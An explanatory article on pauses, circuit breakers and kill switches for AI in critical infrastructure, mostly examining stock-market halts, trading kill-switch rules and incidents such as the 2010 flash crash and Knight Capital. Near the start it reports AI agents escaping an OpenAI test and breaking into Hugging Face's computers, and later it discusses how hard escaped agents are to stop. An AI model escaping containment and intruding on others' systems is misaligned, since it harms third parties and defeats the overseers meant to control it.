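# Pauses and kill switches for AI systems in critical infrastructure

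## What a pause, a circuit breaker and a kill switch are

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers lives or the economy, such as power, water, transport, health care, communications and payments. The companies that run these systems increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI), both near their machinery and in their offices. A pause or a kill switch is a way to stop such an AI system while it is running. The idea is older than AI. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and chemical plants shut themselves down when pressure or temperature passes a limit. Much of the current debate is about how far those older arrangements apply to AI.

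In 2026, stopping AI systems became a political issue as well as an engineering one. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of the most capable models made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) observes that neither the models' withdrawal nor the end of the intrusion relied on rules written for AI. The government used export controls, and Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion without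 anyone there knowing its source. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that the study retained, nobody stopped the system. Few of those incidents resemble a fault in a power station, so the figure cannot serve as an estimate for infrastructure, but it suggests that stopping an AI system is not yet a practised routine.

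A **pause** is a temporary stop or slowdown that ends after a set time or once a stated condition is met, as when a lifeguard clears a pool until a storm passes. A **circuit breaker** is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity passes a fixed limit. It is named after the household device that cuts off a circuit carrying too much current. A **kill switch**, like the red button on a table saw, quickly stops a running system with no set time for restarting it. **Throttling** limits how fast or how much a system may act without stopping it. For example, phone companies slow the connections of customers who have used up their month's data.

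These categories overlap. "Circuit breaker" describes how a stop begins and "pause" describes how it ends, so a trading halt that starts at a price limit and lifts after some minutes is both. Political usage is looser. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "kill switch" for anything that could rapidly interrupt an AI system or restrict its activities, which would include throttling. Anyone reading a bill with "kill switch" in its title therefore has to check what the text provides for.

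### The five parts of a stop

Every stop, whether it is called a pause, a circuit breaker or a kill switch, has five parts. The **trigger** is the signal that sets off the stop, and the limit at which it does so. A person or device then makes the **decision** to act on that signal. The **point of action** is what the stop acts on, such as a power supply, a valve or a password. The **fallback** is whatever does the system's work while it is stopped. The **restart** has a condition, which is what someone must show or do before the system may run again.

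An escalator has all five. The trigger for the red button is whatever a bystander sees, such as a fall or a trapped shoe. Other triggers are automatic. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Escalator Machinery and Equipment*, a state safety rule, calls for devices that cut the power if a step chain breaks, if an object wedges between a step and the side panel near the bottom, or if an upward escalator starts running backwards. Most escalators must also have a speed governor, which cuts the power at a preset speed no more than 40 percent above the rated speed. The governor is a circuit breaker, and the button is a kill switch that cuts the same power.

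The governor acts without a human decision. Anyone present may press the button without permission, but the button doesn't help if nobody presses it. On February 27, 2026, at Davis station near Boston, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. This was a **missed trip**, a failure to stop when something dangerous was happening.

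The opposite error is a **false trip**, a stop when nothing dangerous was happening, and on an escalator it can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider. Boston's authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in McCluskey's case. Two cases are weak evidence that the campaign worked, but almost all of the difference was in how long people took to notice and decide, because the escalator itself stops quickly.

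An escalator's emergency stop button cuts the power to the driving machine. The brake needs electricity to stay open, so it closes by itself when the power goes, and the California rule forbids any deliberate delay. The rule also limits the brake's deceleration of a descending escalator to 0.91 metres per second squared. At half a metre per second, a common escalator speed, the steps therefore need at least 0.55 seconds and about 14 centimetres to stop. Motionless steps are the escalator's **safe state**, a condition in which a stopped system does no further damage.

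Stopping an escalator causes unusually little disruption because people can still use it as a staircase, although some riders will need a lift. That is a large part of why the law can let anyone press the red stop button. The button cannot restart the escalator. Restarting it takes a key, in a switch within sight of the steps, so that whoever turns the key can see whether somebody is still lying there.

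Perez instead divides the subject into four questions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. These questions suit a lawyer, and they cover the trigger, the decision and the point of action in more detail than the list above. Perez also discusses fallback and restart, but not as separate questions. For infrastructure, both need to be listed with the others, because a town cannot go without water while engineers find out why the AI failed.

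### Three places where AI meets infrastructure

The first place is the equipment itself, where AI helps to dispatch power on a grid, dose chemicals in a water works or steer a vehicle. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts uses of AI by their distance from the machinery. The typical AI close to the machinery, among sensors, controllers and control rooms, is a predictive model rather than a chatbot. Some controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

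According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, on a grid that increasingly operates by the second, much faster than human operators can respond. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that power generators also use AI in plant operations and to bid power into the market.

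AI agents also work in the offices and business software of infrastructure companies, where CISA places most uses of language models. Engineers at Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, use agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for parts of their interconnection studies, the analyses that come before a new generator joins the grid. AWS estimates that data preparation that took about two weeks by hand now takes hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Conventional software still runs the physical simulations, and the engineers make the final decisions. If someone switched the agents off, Duke would have to prepare the data by hand again, but its customers would not lose power.

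An AI agent used for office work becomes a risk to equipment once it has standing access to the control network. CISA therefore favours designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent access to the network. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement rather than a survey result, but if it is right, most utilities could stop such a system but would have no good way to tell whether the alarm was genuine or whether it was safe to switch the system back on.

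Supervision of both uses is at an early stage. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York has since audited its utilities' use of AI and that regulators there warned of new risks to critical infrastructure. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes an industry toolkit, still in development, for judging whether an AI application is ready for use in operations.

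An AI agent can also attack infrastructure from outside. Its owner may be a criminal, a foreign state or, as in the Hugging Face case, a laboratory unaware of what its own agents are doing. The company under attack sees an intrusion but may not know which model is behind it, or whether a model is involved at all.

No single switch can cover all three places. If a government could order a developer to turn off a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the order would halt any office agent running on that model and every other customer's work, much as Anthropic's withdrawal did in June. It would not affect a small predictive model inside a substation controller. It would help against an attacker only if investigators had traced the attack to that model and the attacker was using the developer's service. Someone with a copy of the model's weights,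 the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on other machines.

A switch inside the plant can take an AI controller out of service, but it can't stop an outside agent, which runs elsewhere. CISA asks for a failsafe that returns the process to traditional automation or manual control. Someone has to design that return, because a chemical process holds heat and pressure in check, and Perez explains that cutting it off abruptly can cause the very release the stop was meant to prevent. Turning off all of a plant's AI during an attack could also do harm, since some operators may use AI to defend their networks and would lose that defence.

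Against an outside agent, the operator can only close its own accounts and connections. Stopping the agent at its source requires other people. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious customer of a commercial model, whom the provider can block by internet address or by cutting access, with an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, which may call for several broader switches and more coordination. Broader switches cause more collateral damage. Disconnecting a data centre, for example, is far more disruptive than disconnecting one chip. Before giving an order, an official would have to know where the incident comes from, which is the least disruptive measure that would end it, and who controls that measure and how to reach them. An attack may not leave enough time to find this out.

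### The timing rule

A stop protects only if it is complete before the damage is. Written out:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm*

The **time to harm** is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and damage that a stop can no longer prevent. It starts when the sign appears, even if nobody notices it, so slow monitoring leaves less time to stop the system. The time to act ends when the system reaches its safe state. An escalator reaches that state about half a second after someone presses the stop button. An AI agent can take longer because, as Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

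In a hypothetical case, an AI system sets a pump incorrectly, and a pipe will burst 90 seconds after the first abnormal reading unless a valve is closed. The monitor checks every 30 seconds, the operator needs 60 seconds to read the alarm and get a supervisor's approval, and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. In the worst case, the valve closes 100 seconds after the first abnormal reading, so the pipe bursts even though nobody was slow. If the monitor checked every 10 seconds, the valve would close within 80 seconds, before the pipe burst.

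The most time can usually be saved in deciding whether to stop the system. An automatic trigger removes nearly all of that delay, but it also causes false trips that a person might have caught. Relying on one is in tension with CISA's advice to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. That advice is sound when a change takes minutes to do damage. On a grid that operates by the second, a person can approve in advance what the AI may do, but cannot stop it in time.

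No law can reduce the time to act below a certain minimum. A train needs a certain distance to brake, and Perez points out that regulators set speed limits and spacing between trains to ensure it has enough. Throttling does the same for AI. A controller that may change a pump's setting by only one percent a minute will usually take longer to cause harm, which may give a human operator time to decide. If harm would occur before any stop could take effect, the only protection is to limit beforehand what the system can do.

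## How stock market circuit breakers and trading kill switches work

American stock markets adopted circuit breakers in response to the crash of October 1987. On October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Its worst single-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8 percent. President Reagan appointed a commission under the investment banker Nicholas Brady to investigate the crash, and its report is usually called the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

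Bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers started the decline, and a strategy called portfolio insurance sped it up. Its users followed a formula that called for selling as prices fell, so each drop led to more selling. On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in stock index futures, which are contracts on the later value of a share index. The strategy was based on the assumption that there would always be buyers. The task force called this an illusion of liquidity (the ability to sell quickly without driving the price down). Investors who might have found the shares cheap needed time to assess them. Only about 3 percent of all shares changed hands during the decline, but the market lost roughly $1 trillion in value.

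The task force's case for halts follows from this account. A halt gives brokers and clearing houses, which collect what buyers and sellers owe each other, time to settle up and make sure that everyone can pay. It also gives bargain hunters time to see how many shares are for sale and bid for them. Traders who know that the market will stop after a large fall can't expect to sell everything in an afternoon, which may discourage strategies like portfolio insurance even if no halt ever happens.

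The task force conceded that a halt can trap investors who want to sell and disrupt trades meant to offset other risks, but argued that a market under this much pressure stops anyway. In October 1987, the order system of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) clogged, communication lines jammed, and exchanges improvised halts in individual stocks, options and futures. This is a strong argument for planning halts in advance, but it doesn't establish how far prices should fall before trading stops.

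The improvised stops also did damage. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices of futures and shares close together by buying futures when they are cheap relative to the shares and selling the shares. When the NYSE order system they needed for these trades clogged, they stopped buying futures. Futures prices then fell far below share prices, and the gap scared off potential share buyers. The task force therefore wanted any halt to cover shares, futures and options together.

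The Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis* reports that John Phelan, the head of the NYSE, accepted much of the commission's analysis but did not endorse new circuit breakers. In May 1988 a government working group nevertheless proposed a halt when the Dow had fallen 250 points, and a two-hour halt if the fall reached 400 points after trading reopened. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* quotes Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as hoping that nobody would ever see a circuit breaker trip. He wanted it for rare events when the market itself was breaking down, not to interfere with an orderly market that was falling sharply. The current rules use percentages instead of points, so the size of the fall that triggers a halt stays in proportion to the index. A fall of 250 points was about 11 percent of the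 Dow's level just before October 19, 1987, but it would be 0.6 percent of a Dow at 40,000.

### The market-wide breaker

The present rule ran as a pilot until March 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, then made it permanent in an order with the title *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains how it works. The measured quantity is the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, and the exchanges compare it with its closing value on the previous trading day. There are three limits. This is how they work on the day after the index has closed at 5,000:

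| Level | Fall | Index value | From 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to 4:00 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4,650 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 4,350 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index falls to 4,650 at 10:00 a.m., trading in all stocks stops until at least 10:15. If the index then recovers to 4,800 and drops back to 4,600, trading continues, because Level 1 and Level 2 can each halt the market only once a day. A fall to 4,350 would trigger the second halt, and a fall to 4,000 would stop trading until the next morning. Under an earlier version of the rule, reproduced on the securities-law blog BrokeAndBroker, the exchange publishes the day's three levels before the market opens, so nobody has to calculate them while prices are falling.

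The exception for the late afternoon probably has to do with the closing auction at 4:00 p.m., which sets the day's official prices. The NYSE holds no reopening auctions after 3:50, and a stock that has not reopened by then stays halted until the closing auction. A 15-minute halt that began at 3:35 would therefore end regular trading for the day after a fall of only 7 percent. The drawback of the exception is that the index could lose 19 percent in the last 35 minutes without any market-wide halt.

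During a halt, no shares change hands, but for the shares it lists, the NYSE still accepts new orders that can take part in an auction and lets traders change or cancel earlier ones. It rejects orders that must trade immediately or expire, and it cancels hidden orders. Orders to buy or sell at whatever price the market offers stay in place unless traders withdraw them, which they have at least 15 minutes to do. The NYSE's options markets also halt, and the exchange nullifies any options trade made after the trigger.

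Trading restarts with a reopening auction. The exchange collects orders and executes them together at one price, whereas in normal trading it matches them one by one as they arrive. Suppose that at $91 buyers want 40,000 shares of a company and sellers offer 60,000, while at $89 both figures are 55,000. The stock reopens at $89, and everyone who was willing to pay more or accept less trades at that price. A large sell order that might have pushed the price down several dollars in normal trading is matched with all the buyers at once.

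At the NYSE, the auction is run by a designated market maker, a firm responsible for orderly trading in a particular stock. If conditions are difficult, the firm may run the auction by hand, and the stock then reopens late. On two sister exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, the auction is electronic and the price must fall within a preset range called a collar. If no price inside the collar works, the software widens it and tries again five minutes later. The 15 minutes are therefore a minimum, and in practice each stock restarts when its auction finds a price that can match the waiting orders. Other exchanges that trade the stock wait until they receive new price limits for it.

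### Limits on single stocks

A market-wide breaker does not trigger when a single company's shares collapse but the index barely moves. On May 6, 2010, prices of many individual shares plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) recounts that the exchanges responded with single-stock breakers, which paused trading during extreme price moves. They then replaced these with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which has the advantage of blocking trades at extreme prices before they happen. The SEC approved the system as a pilot in 2012, and it became permanent in 2019.

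According to the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint body for the system, two central data processors calculate each stock's average trading price over the past five minutes, which is its reference price. They then set a band around that price and, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains, send the band to the whole market. For shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, the band extends 5 percent either way. Most other shares above $3 have a 10 percent band, and cheaper shares have wider ones. If a large company's share has a reference price of $100, exchanges may execute trades in it only between $95 and $105.

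Suppose sellers now push the price down until the lowest offer on any exchange is $95 and buyers are bidding less. Trading enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If all the shares offered at $95 are bought or withdrawn in that time, normal trading resumes. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange. It can extend the pause by five minutes, and a reopening auction follows. The 15-second wait protects against false trips with little delay, since the effect of a mistaken order or a brief shortage of buyers will often pass in that time.

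The band moves with the share's five-minute average price. If the average slips to $98, the reference price becomes $98 and the lower limit drops to $93.10. The processors update the reference price only when the average has changed by at least 1 percent, and they leave each reference price in place for at least 30 seconds. A share can therefore lose a third of its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough for the band to keep up. The single-stock rule resembles throttling in that it limits how quickly a price may move. The market-wide breaker instead uses the previous day's close all day and responds to the index's total fall, however long that takes.

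As with the market-wide breaker, the rules loosen towards the close. In the last 25 minutes the band for large companies doubles, so the share in the example could trade between $90 and $110. If a pause is in force during the last ten minutes, the share does not reopen and the exchange goes straight to its closing procedure.

One case calls for human judgement. If the best bid is $94, outside the band, and the lowest offer is $97, inside it, buyers and sellers are too far apart to trade, but the stock is not in a limit state. The listing exchange may then declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "abnormal", presumably because a wide gap is ordinary in some stocks and alarming in others.

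The process for reopening paused stocks has needed more fixing than the price bands. A stock that reopens at a poor price can quickly hit its new band and pause again. A later amendment made the reopening process more uniform across the listing exchanges, which should reduce these repeat pauses, according to a commentary in Markets Media. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands, but this is the exchanges' assessment of their own system, so it is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

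The bands originally covered only the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. This gap is growing as American exchanges move towards trading 23 hours a day. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that overnight trading accounts for only about 0.9 percent of share volume but has grown by 359 percent in a year. The SEC (2026) has approved separate price bands for the night. The National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gave December 6, 2026, as the expected start at Nasdaq and NYSE Arca and described how the bands would work. The lower limit is generally 20 percent below the official closing price or the last sale as of 7:30 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20 percent above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $100 and last sold at $102 could trade between $80 and $122.40. These limits do not change during the night. With so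 few trades, a five-minute average would often be based on one or two sales, or none.

### Price limits and short pauses in futures

Stock index futures trade through most of the night, when the market-wide breaker is not operating, and have their own price limit. According to NBC Miami, if S&P 500 futures fall 7 percent between 6:00 p.m. and 9:30 a.m., trading stops until someone is willing to buy at the limit price. The pause has no set length. If no buyer appears, the price stays at the limit until the limit no longer applies.

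The limit also applies to price rises. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reported that futures on the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, hit their upper limit on November 23, 2026, about ten minutes before the stock market opened. The article calls this a halt, but explains that the contracts were only barred from trading above the limit. Anyone willing to sell at or below that price could still have done so.

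Futures exchanges also use pauses of only a few seconds to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a stated level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME Group, which runs the main Chicago futures exchanges, checks whether such a chain would carry the price beyond a preset range. If it would, the exchange's computers stop matching orders for a few seconds while traders continue to enter and cancel them. The pause is too short for a person to study the news, but it gives other firms' trading software time to send buy orders, which may be enough to steady the price in a market where most of the selling is automatic.

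### Controls on one trading firm

Market-wide halts stop every firm from trading, which is wasteful if the trouble comes from one firm's software. In 2012, a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators therefore also require controls that act on a single firm. Some limit the orders a firm may send to the market, and others withdraw orders it has already sent.

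In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for their own trading. They must reject any order that would exceed these limits, and block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or resemblance to orders already sent. If a customer with a $10 million limit has used $9.8 million, the broker must reject an order for $500,000 but can still accept one for $100,000.

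Brokers must check orders before they reach the market because errors in automated trading compound rapidly and an error at one firm can spread across markets, as SEC staff point out in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the limits, so that a trader who reaches a limit cannot raise it. Only the broker may adjust the limits during the day, and it may not give that power to a customer, even one in the same corporate group. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule does not set dollar amounts, because a sensible limit for a pension fund would be too high for a small hedge fund. Each broker chooses its own limits and must be able to justify them, so the quality of the protection depends on the broker's judgement.

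The European Union also requires a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, sets detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Such a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. To cancel selectively, it has to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button for all of them, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any chosen part of them. *Emergency Controls*, a help page from the trading software company CQG, describes how a user selects orders by trader, account,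 contract or algorithm and then has to confirm the cancellation.

Each firm decides who may press the kill switch and writes a policy on its use. The regulation requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, either have access to the switch or can always reach someone who does. It also requires a risk control team that does not report to the traders to monitor their algorithms in real time, alongside them, and to have the standing to challenge them. The trader running a failing algorithm may also be the person most inclined to keep it running.

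Exchanges also have a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to do so itself (for example, because its computers have frozen), if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading.

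The kill switch cancels only orders that have not yet traded. Completed trades stand, so the firm still owns whatever its algorithm bought. Cancelling orders also does not stop the algorithm from sending new ones. RTS 6 requires the firm to have separate arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and for managing the remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut down the algorithm without creating disorder in the market, and it must test these arrangements every year. A firm that supplies a large share of the bids in a stock could cause a price drop by suddenly withdrawing them, so ESMA recommends gradual procedures alongside the kill switch.

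A human decision also takes time. RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a suspicious event. An algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before the alert appeared, and more while someone read it. The regulation therefore also requires limits on the price, value and number of orders, and an automatic throttle on repeated trades. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

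### Why market halts are workable

Market-wide halts depend on four conditions. One is an agreed public number. Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent, and nobody has to establish why it fell or whether the sellers are panicking. A limit of 6 or 8 percent might work as well, but it is important that the exchanges settled on a figure before the crisis, when nobody knew who would lose money because of it.

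A trading halt also covers, in effect, the whole market. American shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, but these receive the same central data and follow the same rules, so a seller cannot avoid a halt by moving to another exchange. This coordination took deliberate work. In 1987 the stock and futures markets stopped and started separately, and each made the other's problems worse.

Traders also know in advance when the earliest reopening auction can take place, so they can prepare their orders for it. No official has to certify that the market is safe again or that the cause of the fall has gone away. If the auction doesn't produce a price, the exchange tries again later. After a Level 3 fall, the exchanges open the next morning.

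Finally, a market has a safe state in which nobody trades. During a halt, shareholders still own their shares and the companies keep operating. A halt does hurt some people, such as an investor who needs cash that afternoon, but 15 minutes without trading rarely does lasting harm. Exchanges can therefore tolerate false trips and use an automatic rule to trigger halts. A single firm that uses its kill switch is less protected, because the rest of the market keeps trading and the shares its algorithm bought by mistake may keep losing value until somebody sells them.

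## What trading halts have achieved and where they made things worse

Exchanges have used trading halts for almost four decades, but the evidence on whether they help is limited. Large falls are rare, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt. The most detailed evidence comes from a few days that regulators later reconstructed, in some cases second by second.

### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

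The clearest case of a pause that seems to have helped comes from the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices suddenly fell and then recovered. Prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs what followed. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reproduces the report's summary.

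The company's program aimed to sell, at any price, 9 percent of the market's trading volume, measured over the previous minute. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments. As other buyers disappeared, these firms traded contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Heavy trading also made the program sell faster, because its target depended on volume. By 2:45 the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

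At 2:45:28, CME's safeguard against chains of stop orders paused the futures market for five seconds. According to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the price had just dropped 12.75 points in half a second, and the gap between the best bid and offer had widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. When trading resumed, the gap was back to a quarter of a point, and the price rose more than 40 points, or about 4 percent, in three minutes.

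As CME's executive chairman, Duffy had an interest in crediting its pause, but the regulators describe the same sequence. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, less than half of its total, and it kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. If the pause caused the recovery, it did so by giving buyers time to return. But prices had fallen 5 percent in less than five minutes and might have rebounded without the pause, and one case isn't enough to tell.

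In the stock market, pauses made things worse that same afternoon. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data for errors and see how much the firm stood to lose. This was sensible for any one firm, but many systems stopped at about the same time. Some firms switched to trading by hand and could follow only a few of their usual shares because volume had grown nearly tenfold, while others withdrew from the market altogether.

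With so few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder bids that market makers post far below the real price to meet their duty to quote. A few shares sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the close. The market-wide breaker did not trip because, under the limits of the time, only a 20 percent fall would have halted trading that late in the day, and the Dow's loss stayed just short of 10 percent.

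### Knight Capital's missing stop

Knight Capital's loss on August 1, 2012, shows what can happen without an automatic stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to the installation of new code meant for eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a marker on customers' orders that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server the technician missed, the marker still switched on Power Peg.

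Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when the whole order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, and had not retested Power Peg afterward. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors also got wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

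The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had followed up the first e-mail would have had time to find the fault by hand.

Once the market opened, no human could have acted fast enough to prevent a large loss. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a pace that would have exceeded the limit within the first second. Senior staff noticed the positions growing, but their monitoring screen relied on someone watching it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

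Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC's rule on automatic limits was already in force, but Knight had no stop that covered the fault that occurred. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The review did not consider what would happen if the order system itself failed. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

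### More than a thousand halts on August 24, 2015

By 2015 the exchanges had price bands for single stocks and the present market-wide limits. On the morning of August 24, amid fears about the Chinese economy, the single-stock bands halted trading far more often than anyone had intended, while the market-wide limits did not trip. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) is the official study, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its main findings.

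By 9:35 a.m., the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8 percent. At that morning's prices, the shares it held were down as much as 8 percent, enough for a Level 1 halt, but the published index fell only 5.2 percent. The company that calculates the index generally uses prices from the exchange where each share is listed. The NYSE, which opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest.

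By the rule's own standard, trading should have halted, but it is hard to find any damage from the failure to halt. The fund was back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt starting at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50 and might have delayed the recovery.

Price bands on single securities caused 1,278 pauses on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange, an average of about three pauses per product. Gerig and Murphy (2016) found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that almost one in five American exchange-traded funds had price moves large enough to trigger a pause.

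These funds were vulnerable because they normally rely on arbitrageurs to keep their prices close to the value of the stocks they hold, as arbitrageurs also do with futures and shares. That morning, nearly half of the underlying stocks had not yet opened on the NYSE, so arbitrageurs could not reliably tell what a fund was worth. Its price fell until it hit the band. If the fund reopened before its holdings had reliable prices, it could easily hit the band again.

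InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a fund trader who argued that fewer halts would have let supply and demand work better. His firm surveyed fund providers, market makers and exchange officials, who agreed that the rules should change but not on how. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) is more favourable to the halts. It says the price bands tripped to prevent wider contagion, and that the problems grew because exchanges responded inconsistently. Compliance Week's explanation fits the numbers better. If pausing were harmful in itself, ordinary company shares should have suffered in the same way, but they accounted for only a small part of the halts.

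### Market-wide halts in China and the United States

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, and abandoned it after four trading days. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5 percent, and the market closed for the day if the fall reached 7 percent. Both limits tripped on January 4. On January 7 they tripped again within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

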